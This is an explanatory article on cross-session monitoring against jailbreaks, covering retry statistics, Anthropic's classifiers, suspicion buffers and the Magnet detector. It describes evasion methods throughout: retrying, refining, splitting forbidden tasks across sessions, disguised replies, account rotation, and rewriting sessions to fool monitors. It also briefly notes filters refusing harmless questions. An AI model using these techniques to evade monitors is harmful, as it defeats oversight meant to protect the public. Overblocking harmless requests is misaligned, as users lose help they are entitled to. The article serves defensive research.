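# Cross-session monitoring and model memory as defenses against repeated manipulation of language models

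## What attackers gain when a model forgets them

Companies train large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons or phishing. Some users respond with a jailbreak, an input meant to make a model give help that its rules forbid. If the jailbreak fails, the user can open a new conversation and use what they learned from the failure, while the model has no record of it. Cross-session monitoring responds to this weakness by judging someone's use of an AI system over many separate conversations, whereas most safety checks cover one conversation at a time.

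*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), a proposal for a cross-session detector, describes an asymmetry in which the attacker keeps state between conversations and the model does not. The reset advantage is what the attacker gains from this.

Providers and researchers have tried to remove the advantage attackers gain when a model forgets them, using monitors, records and memory. It is unclear whether taking away resets reduces misuse, since an attacker who loses one kind of reset may find another. It is also unclear whether a model that remembers manipulation comes to resemble a person who remembers it, or whether its memory mostly gives attackers a new target.

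### Why each session starts in the same state

A session is one conversation with a model, or one run of an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser). Each session has its own context, the text the model reads, which consists of the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the tools' output. The model's replies depend on this text and on the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, which ordinary conversation does not change. Within a session, the model seems to remember only because the service gives it the earlier text again at every turn. By default, a new session uses the same weights but carries over no text from earlier sessions, so the model does not remember them.

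A model can refuse a request one day and answer the same request the next, even from the same starting state, because services usually pick each piece of the output at random, weighted by the model's probabilities.

An attacker can use a reset in three ways. Retrying means sending the same request again in the hope of a different answer. Refining means changing the request after each refusal. In a single conversation, the earlier versions would stay in the context and make the latest one look suspicious, but in a new session it looks like a first request. Decomposing means splitting a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, so that the model may never refuse, and combining the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who sought remote jobs under fake identities and asked a model for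 cover letters and interview answers one at a time.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One try fails with probability 1 − p. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

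1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, an even chance in 69, a 63% chance in 100, and a 99.3% chance in 500. A model that refuses 99 times in 100 would therefore almost certainly fail against a patient attacker who can start over without penalty.

The formula counts one successful attempt as enough. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this with a stricter measure, which counts a request as broken only if every attempt works. The looser measure suits someone who wants a set of instructions, because they can keep the instructions after obtaining them once.

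An attacker who splits a task into pieces needs the model to answer every piece, and retrying makes that more likely. If a task has five pieces and the model answers each with probability 80%, the attacker gets the whole set 33% of the time with one try per piece and 96% of the time with three.

Hughes and colleagues found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) that attack success rose sharply as they sampled more small variations of a prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested repetition without variation. They sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B, a small and now old open model, at a randomness setting that common software uses by default. None of the requests succeeded with one reply each, but half succeeded with 100, according to a second language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing.

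A cruder check, which only looked for stock refusal phrases, counted the attack as successful on all 50 requests, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to err, as well as giving the attacker another chance to succeed. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of useless replies will pass at least one out of 100 about 63% of the time. Measuring success rates over many attempts therefore requires a very accurate judge, and even the 50% figure may be somewhat inflated.

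### Why real tries are not independent

Nguyen and colleagues also state the formula, but warn that it may not hold for requests that differ in difficulty or attackers who adapt. Both complications are common, and they have opposite effects.

When forbidden requests differ in difficulty, repeated tries always break fewer of them than the formula predicts from their average success rate. Suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 1% per try. If every request has exactly that rate, 500 tries at each will break nearly all of them. If ten have a rate of 10% and the other ninety a rate of zero, 500 tries at each will break only the ten, and further tries will not break any more.

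Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that the per-try success rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests still unbroken after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values they use in a simulation, the average success rate per try is 9%. The simple formula would put success after 100 tries above 99.9%, while the Beta model puts it near 74%. An attacker would need about 300 times as many tries to cut the unbroken share to a tenth. From 100 tries per request, their method predicted success at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage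 points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline.

They also found that scoring attacks on only one try can rank them wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

Two recent Anthropic system cards, the documents in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model, contain results that can be compared directly with the formula. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, and the July card for Claude Opus 5 both give the success rate of prompt injections by number of attempts. Prompt injections are hidden instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent reads while working for someone else. The security company Gray Swan built the test from attacks that had succeeded in public competitions.

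| Model | Card | One try | 15 tries, by the formula | 15 tries, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

Rounding could explain the gap between the formula and the reported figure only in the top row. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula gives nearly twice the reported figure. The last row isn't comparable with the rest because the September test has more scenarios than the July one. In every row, fifteen tries still made the attacker six to twelve times as likely to succeed, so resets help the attacker here, though less than they would if the tries were independent.

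A second test shows that the shortfall arises because successes cluster where the model has a particular weak spot. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning mode on, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, Shade would have broken about 18 scenarios, but it broke seven. In a companion test on computer use, five of 2,800 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

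Tries can also fail to be independent because they are identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated sampling is meaningful only if the samples are different attempts. The difference has to come from randomness in the prompt, the model or its defenses.

Attackers benefit from adapting their methods. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then gave it the same 40 scenarios and the same 200 attempts as the original. Against Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 19.47% of attempts, up from 0.3%, and broke 36 scenarios, up from seven. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Gray Swan optimized the attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on, and few real attackers can rehearse like that. Still, the result seems to show that refining an attack can help far more than repeating it. Refinement is also harder to prevent, because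 it can happen on other models. Gray Swan trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models before using it on the newer ones, and a monitor that watches only the final target would miss such practice.

Anthropic also says that real attackers do worse than these figures because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. This holds only if something connects the attempts. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability 1%, that a monitor independently flags 10% of tries, and that the service closes the account at the first flag. The attacker's chance of succeeding by the time the account closes is p / (p + d − pd), where p is the success rate per try and d is the flagging rate, or about 9%. Without closures, the chance of success over 500 tries would be 99.3%. If the attacker can open ten accounts in turn, the chance rises from 9% to about 62%. The value of catching an attacker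 therefore depends heavily on linkage, the service's ability to tell that several sessions or accounts belong to the same person or group.

### Four places to keep a memory

A stateless monitor judges each request or session on its own, while a stateful monitor also uses stored evidence from earlier requests. That evidence can be kept in several places, and how an attacker evades the monitor depends on where it is kept.

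| Where the memory sits | Who holds it | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Within the conversation | The service, which shows it to the model at each turn | Everything, once the session ends |
| In a record for the account | The provider, usually out of the model's sight | The person, once they use another account |
| Across all traffic | The provider | Accounts it cannot link, and anything done on other companies' models or on the attacker's own machine |
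| In the model's persistent memory | The service, which shows it to the model in later sessions | Whatever nobody saved, or somebody deleted |

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can catch an attack that builds up over twenty messages, but not if the user closes the window after the nineteenth and continues in a new conversation.

The natural next step is account-level detection, which judges users by the activity recorded under their accounts. Brown and colleagues describe a defender that stores past queries and responses under a stable account and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. They acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts. Isak and Dressman also file evidence under a user ID and assume the attacker keeps using the same one. Account-level detection hardly applies to prompt injection, because the person who planted the text is not the account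 holder, and the record would accumulate evidence against the victim.

Comparing all traffic can in principle recover what new accounts hide, at the cost of examining a great many harmless people together.

Persistent memory is text or data that the service saves from one session and shows to the model in later ones. Unlike the other stores, it changes the model's own replies. An account record, for example, affects only what the provider does, such as whether it bans someone. Isak and Dressman exclude systems with persistent memory from their study because memory would break their assumption that sessions are independent. Memory also creates a new route for attack, since whoever influences an earlier session may influence what the service saves. Getting false or hostile content stored in this way is called memory poisoning.

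### Recall, false positives and rarity

Any of these stores helps only if a monitor can pick attackers out of it. Recall is the share of real attacks, or of attackers, that a monitor catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless users, conversations or requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. A provider deciding whether to ban someone because of a flag needs to know the precision, which depends on recall, the false-positive rate and how common attackers are.

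A service with a million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is an attacker, would have 100 attackers and 999,900 harmless users. A monitor with 75% recall would catch 75 of the attackers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users, it would also flag 9,999 of them. Of its 10,074 flags, 75 would be correct, a precision of about 0.7%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%. For half of the flags to be correct at 75% recall, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 13,000 harmless users.

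It matters just as much whether the false-positive rate is measured per request or per user. Repeated requests help an attacker, but they also raise a harmless user's chance of being flagged. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a tenth of the figure for the monitor above, a harmless user who sends 500 requests still has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. A service that treated a single flag on an account as proof of guilt would wrongly condemn its heaviest users.

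Memory can also fix the problem if the monitor waits for evidence to build up. Suppose that every user sends 100 requests, that the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless requests and 10% of an attacker's, and that the provider acts only on three or more flags. Nearly every attacker reaches three, but only about 150 of the 999,900 harmless users do, so precision rises to around 40%. This is the best statistical case for keeping records across sessions, but it assumes that false flags fall on harmless users at random, which is often untrue. A security researcher or a toxicologist asks alarming questions every working day, so their flags cluster as an attacker's do, and a longer record makes them look more suspicious.

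## Constitutional Classifiers++: judging a whole conversation

The conversation itself is the easiest place for a service to keep evidence about an attacker, because the service already has the text. Anthropic examines conversations with classifiers, programs that score how likely a text is to be harmful. They run alongside the model and can cut off a reply partway through. Anthropic built them mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

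### The first version and its blind spot

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described two classifiers. One read the input to the model. The other read only the model's reply and updated its score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so that the service could stop the reply as soon as the score crossed a threshold. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models had written from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The list included harmless topics, such as high-school chemistry, to teach the classifiers to distinguish them from forbidden ones.

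The classifiers targeted the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a trick that unlocks one answer is much less dangerous, because someone without training would need reliable help with many steps.

Anthropic red-teamed a prototype by inviting people to attack it and find its weaknesses. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, that version cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised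 refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack this second version for a week. For the first five days, none of the 339 participants got answers to all eight questions. Then four of them did, one with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favored the attackers, since they could use an automatic grader to see how well each attempt had worked, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. The classifiers kept no record of who had set them off, but Anthropic wrote that in real use it could look for people who did so repeatedly and investigate them.

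Some of the winning methods disguised the reply, for example by using an innocent word for a dangerous chemical. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced this weakness to the first version judging inputs and outputs separately. A reply about "food flavorings" looks harmless unless the classifier also reads the user's message, which shows that the flavorings stand for chemicals. Attackers could also scatter a forbidden question across a long, innocent-looking text and have the model put it back together.

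Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were worried by the gap between the two disguises because it suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

### How the newer system works

The main change was to replace the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It first checks the user's prompt, then scores each new batch of tokens in context as the model writes, reusing earlier computation instead of reprocessing the whole text. Scoring the reply in context also helps against scattered questions, which often become recognizable once the model begins to reassemble them.

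The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, because a larger model had to read the replies. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a lightweight first classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first classifier can be oversensitive, because an exchange it flags gets a second check rather than a refusal. In their first cascade, it used about a third as much compute as the better classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the two together used about 43% of the compute needed to run the better one on everything.

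The final system makes the first stage far cheaper by using a linear probe. As a model processes each token, its network produces activations, long lists of intermediate numbers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The total, z, is a logit, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability of harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The activations depend on everything in the context, so earlier turns affect the probe's result too.

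One odd token could produce a high score by accident, so the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight. During training, each label covered a whole exchange, including any harmless opening. If two exchanges began identically and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless and raise its score when the conversation turns harmful, which a defense against gradual escalation needs to do.

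If the probe's score crosses a threshold, an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 1, or a 73% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −3, or 5%. The combined logit is −0.8, or 31%. If the classifier had given 2 instead, the combined logit would be 1.45, or 81%. With a cutoff at 50%, the system would let the exchange continue in the first case and stop it in the second.

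Combining the probe with a small classifier works because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the pair let through fewer attacks than either did alone. It also did better than a pair of separate classifiers and used less compute.

### What the tests found

Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight forbidden questions and asked for one method that would work on all of them. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Language models graded each answer against a list of details taken from an unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced at least six answers that each earned at least half the unguarded model's score.

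| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Share of live requests refused | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

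Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none got all eight questions answered with half the detail an undefended model would give. They could try again after each refusal, so their low success rate already reflects some of the advantage of starting over.

The counts are small, however. If the old pair and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break, and attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap this large in the exchange classifier's favor about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair, a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Between rounds, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave later red-teamers sample questions with their grading lists, which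 probably made the later tests harder to withstand.

A more serious doubt is whether the red-teamers resembled the most capable attackers. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. Automation has improved since then. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked as completed the goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed all the company's bounty participants combined. Anthropic did so after comparing an automated system with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Hours of human effort are therefore a weak guide to how long the classifiers would withstand a well-equipped group.

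The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so roughly 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges passed the closer check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Much of that drop had little to do with the new design, since the version of the old classifier pair that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

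Some of the refusals may have blocked real attacks, so the false-positive rate per request should be no higher than about 0.05%. Nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained, so the figure doesn't measure recall.

The 40-fold reduction in computing is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the old pair. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

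### Classifiers in use during 2026

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to cybersecurity, where a conversation's text often doesn't show whether a request is harmful. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. One category covers work such as penetration testing, in which a professional breaks into a client's systems with permission, but a criminal could make the same requests. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization, and it expects to block these requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. A longer transcript wouldn't solve this, because users can claim any authorization they like.

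Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin may help against known attacks. After the US government imposed export controls over a particular jailbreak, a new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault's July article *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). That figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about. Strict filters also disrupted ordinary use. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the writer describes asking "What is protein?" and being switched to a weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer.

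The largest known failure was an engineering error. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw anything the classifiers would have flagged.

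Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. The gap seems to have done little damage, but Anthropic could check this only because it still had the raw transcripts. A smaller bug in the 2025 prototype sometimes let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

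### What a new conversation erases

In a hypothetical game, a model knows which of 16 numbered boxes holds a prize. It may give hints, but it must not let a player identify the box. The player asks whether the number is above 8, then asks two more questions that each halve the remaining range, leaving two neighboring numbers. The player now asks whether the number is even.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation has the evidence to stop the reply, because the answer would leave only one box. If it saw only the last question, it would be right to let the reply through, because that answer alone would leave eight boxes. A real classifier learns from examples and doesn't count boxes, but its judgment also depends on how much of the conversation it reads.

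If the player instead opens a new conversation after the third question and asks there whether the number is even, the question looks like a request for a first hint. The player combines the answer with their notes to identify the box. The first conversation left two possibilities and the second left eight, so neither broke the rule. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the text it receives no longer contains the evidence from the first conversation. The probe's running average and the reused computation don't carry over either, and the exchange classifier is a stateless monitor between sessions.

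How much an attacker gains by starting a new conversation depends on how they used the earlier turns. In gradual escalation, a user moves from innocent requests toward a forbidden one, relying on the earlier turns to make the model more willing. Starting a new conversation removes that influence, and if the user rebuilds it, the classifier reads the buildup again. An exchange classifier is therefore well suited to this attack. It is much less effective against decomposition and refining, where the attacker needs only what they learned from the earlier turns.

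This argument is based more on how the system works than on direct tests. Anthropic included multi-turn attacks in its training data, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for gradual escalation. They also cut the exchanges in their probe experiments to at most 20,000 tokens, so those experiments provide little evidence about very long conversations.

Anthropic has added a slower check that gives attackers less to learn from. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the service adds after each of Claude's replies, asking the model to assess the conversation so far. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. The 78% and 94% figures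 measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count attacks that fooled both.

According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, self-assessment worked poorly as a live block, cutting attackers' success only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could tell at once which message had triggered it and try variations. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background and groups the flags by organization every night, so reviewers can notice a customer whose conversations are repeatedly flagged. In November 2026, Anthropic also opened a public beta of a tool for business customers whose data it does not retain. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

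## Two records kept for each user: the suspicion buffer and Magnet

A provider that stores evidence under each user's account has to decide what to keep, because a busy account produces thousands of prompts and the few that matter in a decomposition attack look harmless. Researchers have tested two kinds of record. The suspicion buffer holds the prompts that looked worst when they arrived, while Magnet holds a checklist of what the user has obtained from the model so far.

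### How splitting a task reduces refusals

Isak and Dressman measured how much an attacker gains by spreading a task over sessions. They broke two forbidden projects, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon, into steps. They gave these steps to nine models in three ways: all in one message, one after another in a single conversation, or each to a fresh agent. A fresh agent sometimes received the product of an earlier step, but never the earlier conversation. Each method had 360 runs. The average attack success rate was 18.7% with one message, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions.

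Some attacks failed because the model refused, and others because an early step went wrong and left later agents without what they needed. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures as the steps were spread more widely. The gain therefore seems to come from hiding the plan, since no agent in the third setup saw more than a fragment of it.

"Success" meant earning at least half the points on a checklist, so it didn't require a finished product. The grading was also loose in places. Two of the eight points for the phishing kit were for leaving out a telltale label, and the grading model awarded each of them to GPT-5.6 Sol in 21.7% of runs, although it never produced the page or email in question. Splitting also didn't help against every model. It made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned no points on the weapon.

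Brown and colleagues found a similar effect with questions that an attacker would struggle to answer alone. The main part of their test set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, is 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak, unguarded models usually get wrong. The attacker used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to split each question into parts, send them to a stronger model as separate queries, and work out an answer from the replies. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48.3% of the parts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42%.

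With GPT-5's help, the small model got up to 50.6% of the questions right, compared with about 30% when it answered the parts itself. The best conventional jailbreak reached 18.7% against GPT-5. The benefit shrinks if the attacker already has a good model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, scored 73% with or without GPT-5's answers.

### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

A monitor that reads each part of a split question separately does poorly. Brown and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. After Brown and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the prompts, its scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

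This test was demanding because the classifier had to distinguish one kind of biology question from another. The harmless items were parts of questions from WMDP, an older hazardous-knowledge test that the guarded models almost never refused to answer.

The simplest way to add memory is a rolling window, in which a model judges the user's latest prompts together. Brown and colleagues assumed that about 30 would fit. The window worked when at least one prompt in ten was harmful, but an attacker can push evidence out of it with harmless questions. If an attacker splits a task into six parts and sends 30 harmless prompts after each one, the window never contains two parts at once, so no judge, however capable, can assess them together.

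The suspicion buffer ranks prompts by how harmful they look rather than by when they arrived. The tuned Llama Guard scores every prompt, and the service keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring ones from any session. A harmless prompt can therefore displace a suspicious one only by scoring higher. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the buffer from most to least suspicious and classifies the user as harmful or harmless. If the classification is harmful, the service denies the user's later requests.

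Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts. With the tuned 8B model as the judge, AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, cutting the chance of ranking a pair in the wrong order from 29% to 14%. The 8B model's starting figure is the same as its score on single prompts, so the starting figures probably measure how well the judges rank prompts, while the final figures measure how well they rank users. The gains are therefore approximate.

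A rough calculation suggests why the larger judge benefited more. Its AUC of 0.76 is consistent with scores for harmful and harmless prompts that follow two equally wide bell curves, with averages one standard deviation apart. Suppose an attacker sends 400 prompts, of which four are harmful. A prompt must score in about the top 7.5% to enter the buffer, and only a third of harmful prompts would do so. The buffer would then hold one or two of the four harmful prompts, among nearly 30 harmless ones.

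A harmless user who sent 400 prompts would also have a full buffer, and every prompt in it would score higher than the average attack prompt, so scores alone can hardly distinguish this user from an attacker. The judge has to determine whether the prompts form a plan, which requires a more capable model.

Dilution still caused many false flags. Brown and colleagues set the monitors to a recall of 90% and varied the harmful share of prompts from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4,000. Between 81% and 87% of the buffer's flags were wrong. Their table labels these figures a false-positive rate, but each is one minus the precision, which is the share of all flags that were wrong. Encouragingly, this share barely changed as harmful prompts became rarer, while for a monitor that judged each prompt on its own it rose from 84% to nearly 100%.

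The share of harmless users such a buffer would flag depends on how common attackers are. At 17% precision and 90% recall, it would wrongly flag about 4% of harmless users if one user in 100 were an attacker, and nearly half if one in ten were.

### Reading the whole history or a compressed one

Models can now read far more than 30 prompts, so a provider might skip the ranking and give the judge everything. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared that approach with using a compressed history. The test set, CSTM-Bench, has 26 attacks on AI agents, each scattered among harmless sessions. It also has 28 harmless cases, half of which imitate the structure of an attack, for example with a long run of routine approvals before a final request.

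Azarafrooz used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in three setups. It read one session at a time, the full history in order, or a buffer with 50 slots. A separate program filled the buffer with the messages that were most unusual for the agent's job. For each job, such as customer support, a language model first wrote sentences that fit the job's rules. An embedding model then turned each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The program scored each new message x by its distance from those sentences:

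s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the acceptable sentences and Σ describes how they vary. A difference counts for more in a direction where acceptable sentences hardly vary. A message entered the buffer if it was further from the average than 90% of the acceptable sentences were. When the buffer was full, the program merged two similar entries and kept the text of the more unusual one.

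Azarafrooz ran the test twice. For the second run, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the sessions that the judge had flagged when judging them individually, trying up to six times to make each look innocent. The model had to keep details such as file names and web addresses, which could still link the sessions.

| What the judge read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, rewritten | False alarms on attack-shaped harmless cases |
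|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Full history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The longest history took up less than 15% of the judge's context window. Even when the judge read the full history, which contained all the evidence, it missed half of the rewritten attacks. A larger context window is not enough if the relevant text is buried in harmless material.

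The buffer's advantage came almost entirely from attacks in which at least one session looked harmful on its own. After the rewriting, 14 attacks fit this description, and the judge caught eight of them from the full history and 13 from the buffer. In the other 12, no session looked harmful on its own, and the judge caught five from the full history and six from the buffer. The buffer barely helped the judge connect pieces that each looked innocent, which is what detecting decomposition requires.

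With so few cases, Azarafrooz calls the numbers directional. The scenarios are synthetic, and Claude models served as both judge and rewriter.

### Magnet's checklist

Isak and Dressman object to any ranking of prompts because a user can give any request an innocent purpose, and nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter later. Ranking means discarding some prompts before the other pieces have arrived. Their detector, Magnet, records what the model gave users and ignores what they say they want.

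Experts first write a list of capabilities and note which of them each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks each listed capability 1 if the session produced it and 0 if not. Magnet then merges this row of marks into the account's record with a bitwise OR, an operation that gives 1 wherever either row has a 1. After n sessions the record is

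V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

where v₁ is the row for the first session, and so on. The service flags the account once the record contains a chosen fraction of the parts of any listed attack.

Suppose that a harmful whole has four parts, A to D, and that the service flags an account holding three of them.

| Session | What the model produced | Session's row (A B C D) | Account's record (A B C D) |
|---|---|---|---|
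| 1 | A | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | Nothing on the list | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | C | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 4 | A again | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 5 | B | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |

The service flags the account after session 5, before the user has obtained D. Two hundred harmless sessions in between would not have changed the outcome, because an OR never turns a 1 back into a 0. A reviewer can also easily check the reason for the flag, which is that the account has three of the four parts.

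Magnet does not record refused requests, because they produce nothing. Someone who tries a jailbreak 100 times without success still has an empty Magnet record, but those attempts would fill a suspicion buffer. Magnet is thus a defense against decomposition, and the buffer is better suited to catching people who retry and refine.

### How well Magnet detected attacks

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The set mixed attacks with ordinary conversations from WildChat-1M, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and with attack attempts that had failed. One detector judged each session separately. Another kept a compressed history, consisting of the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks, and judged them together. The third was Magnet. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash to read the text. The comparison uses F1, which combines precision and recall into one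 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The percentages fit a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. If so, the detectors caught 75, 121 and 126 attacks and wrongly flagged three, seven and six harmless cases. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. Magnet caught five more attacks than the compressed history did, a difference that could easily be chance.

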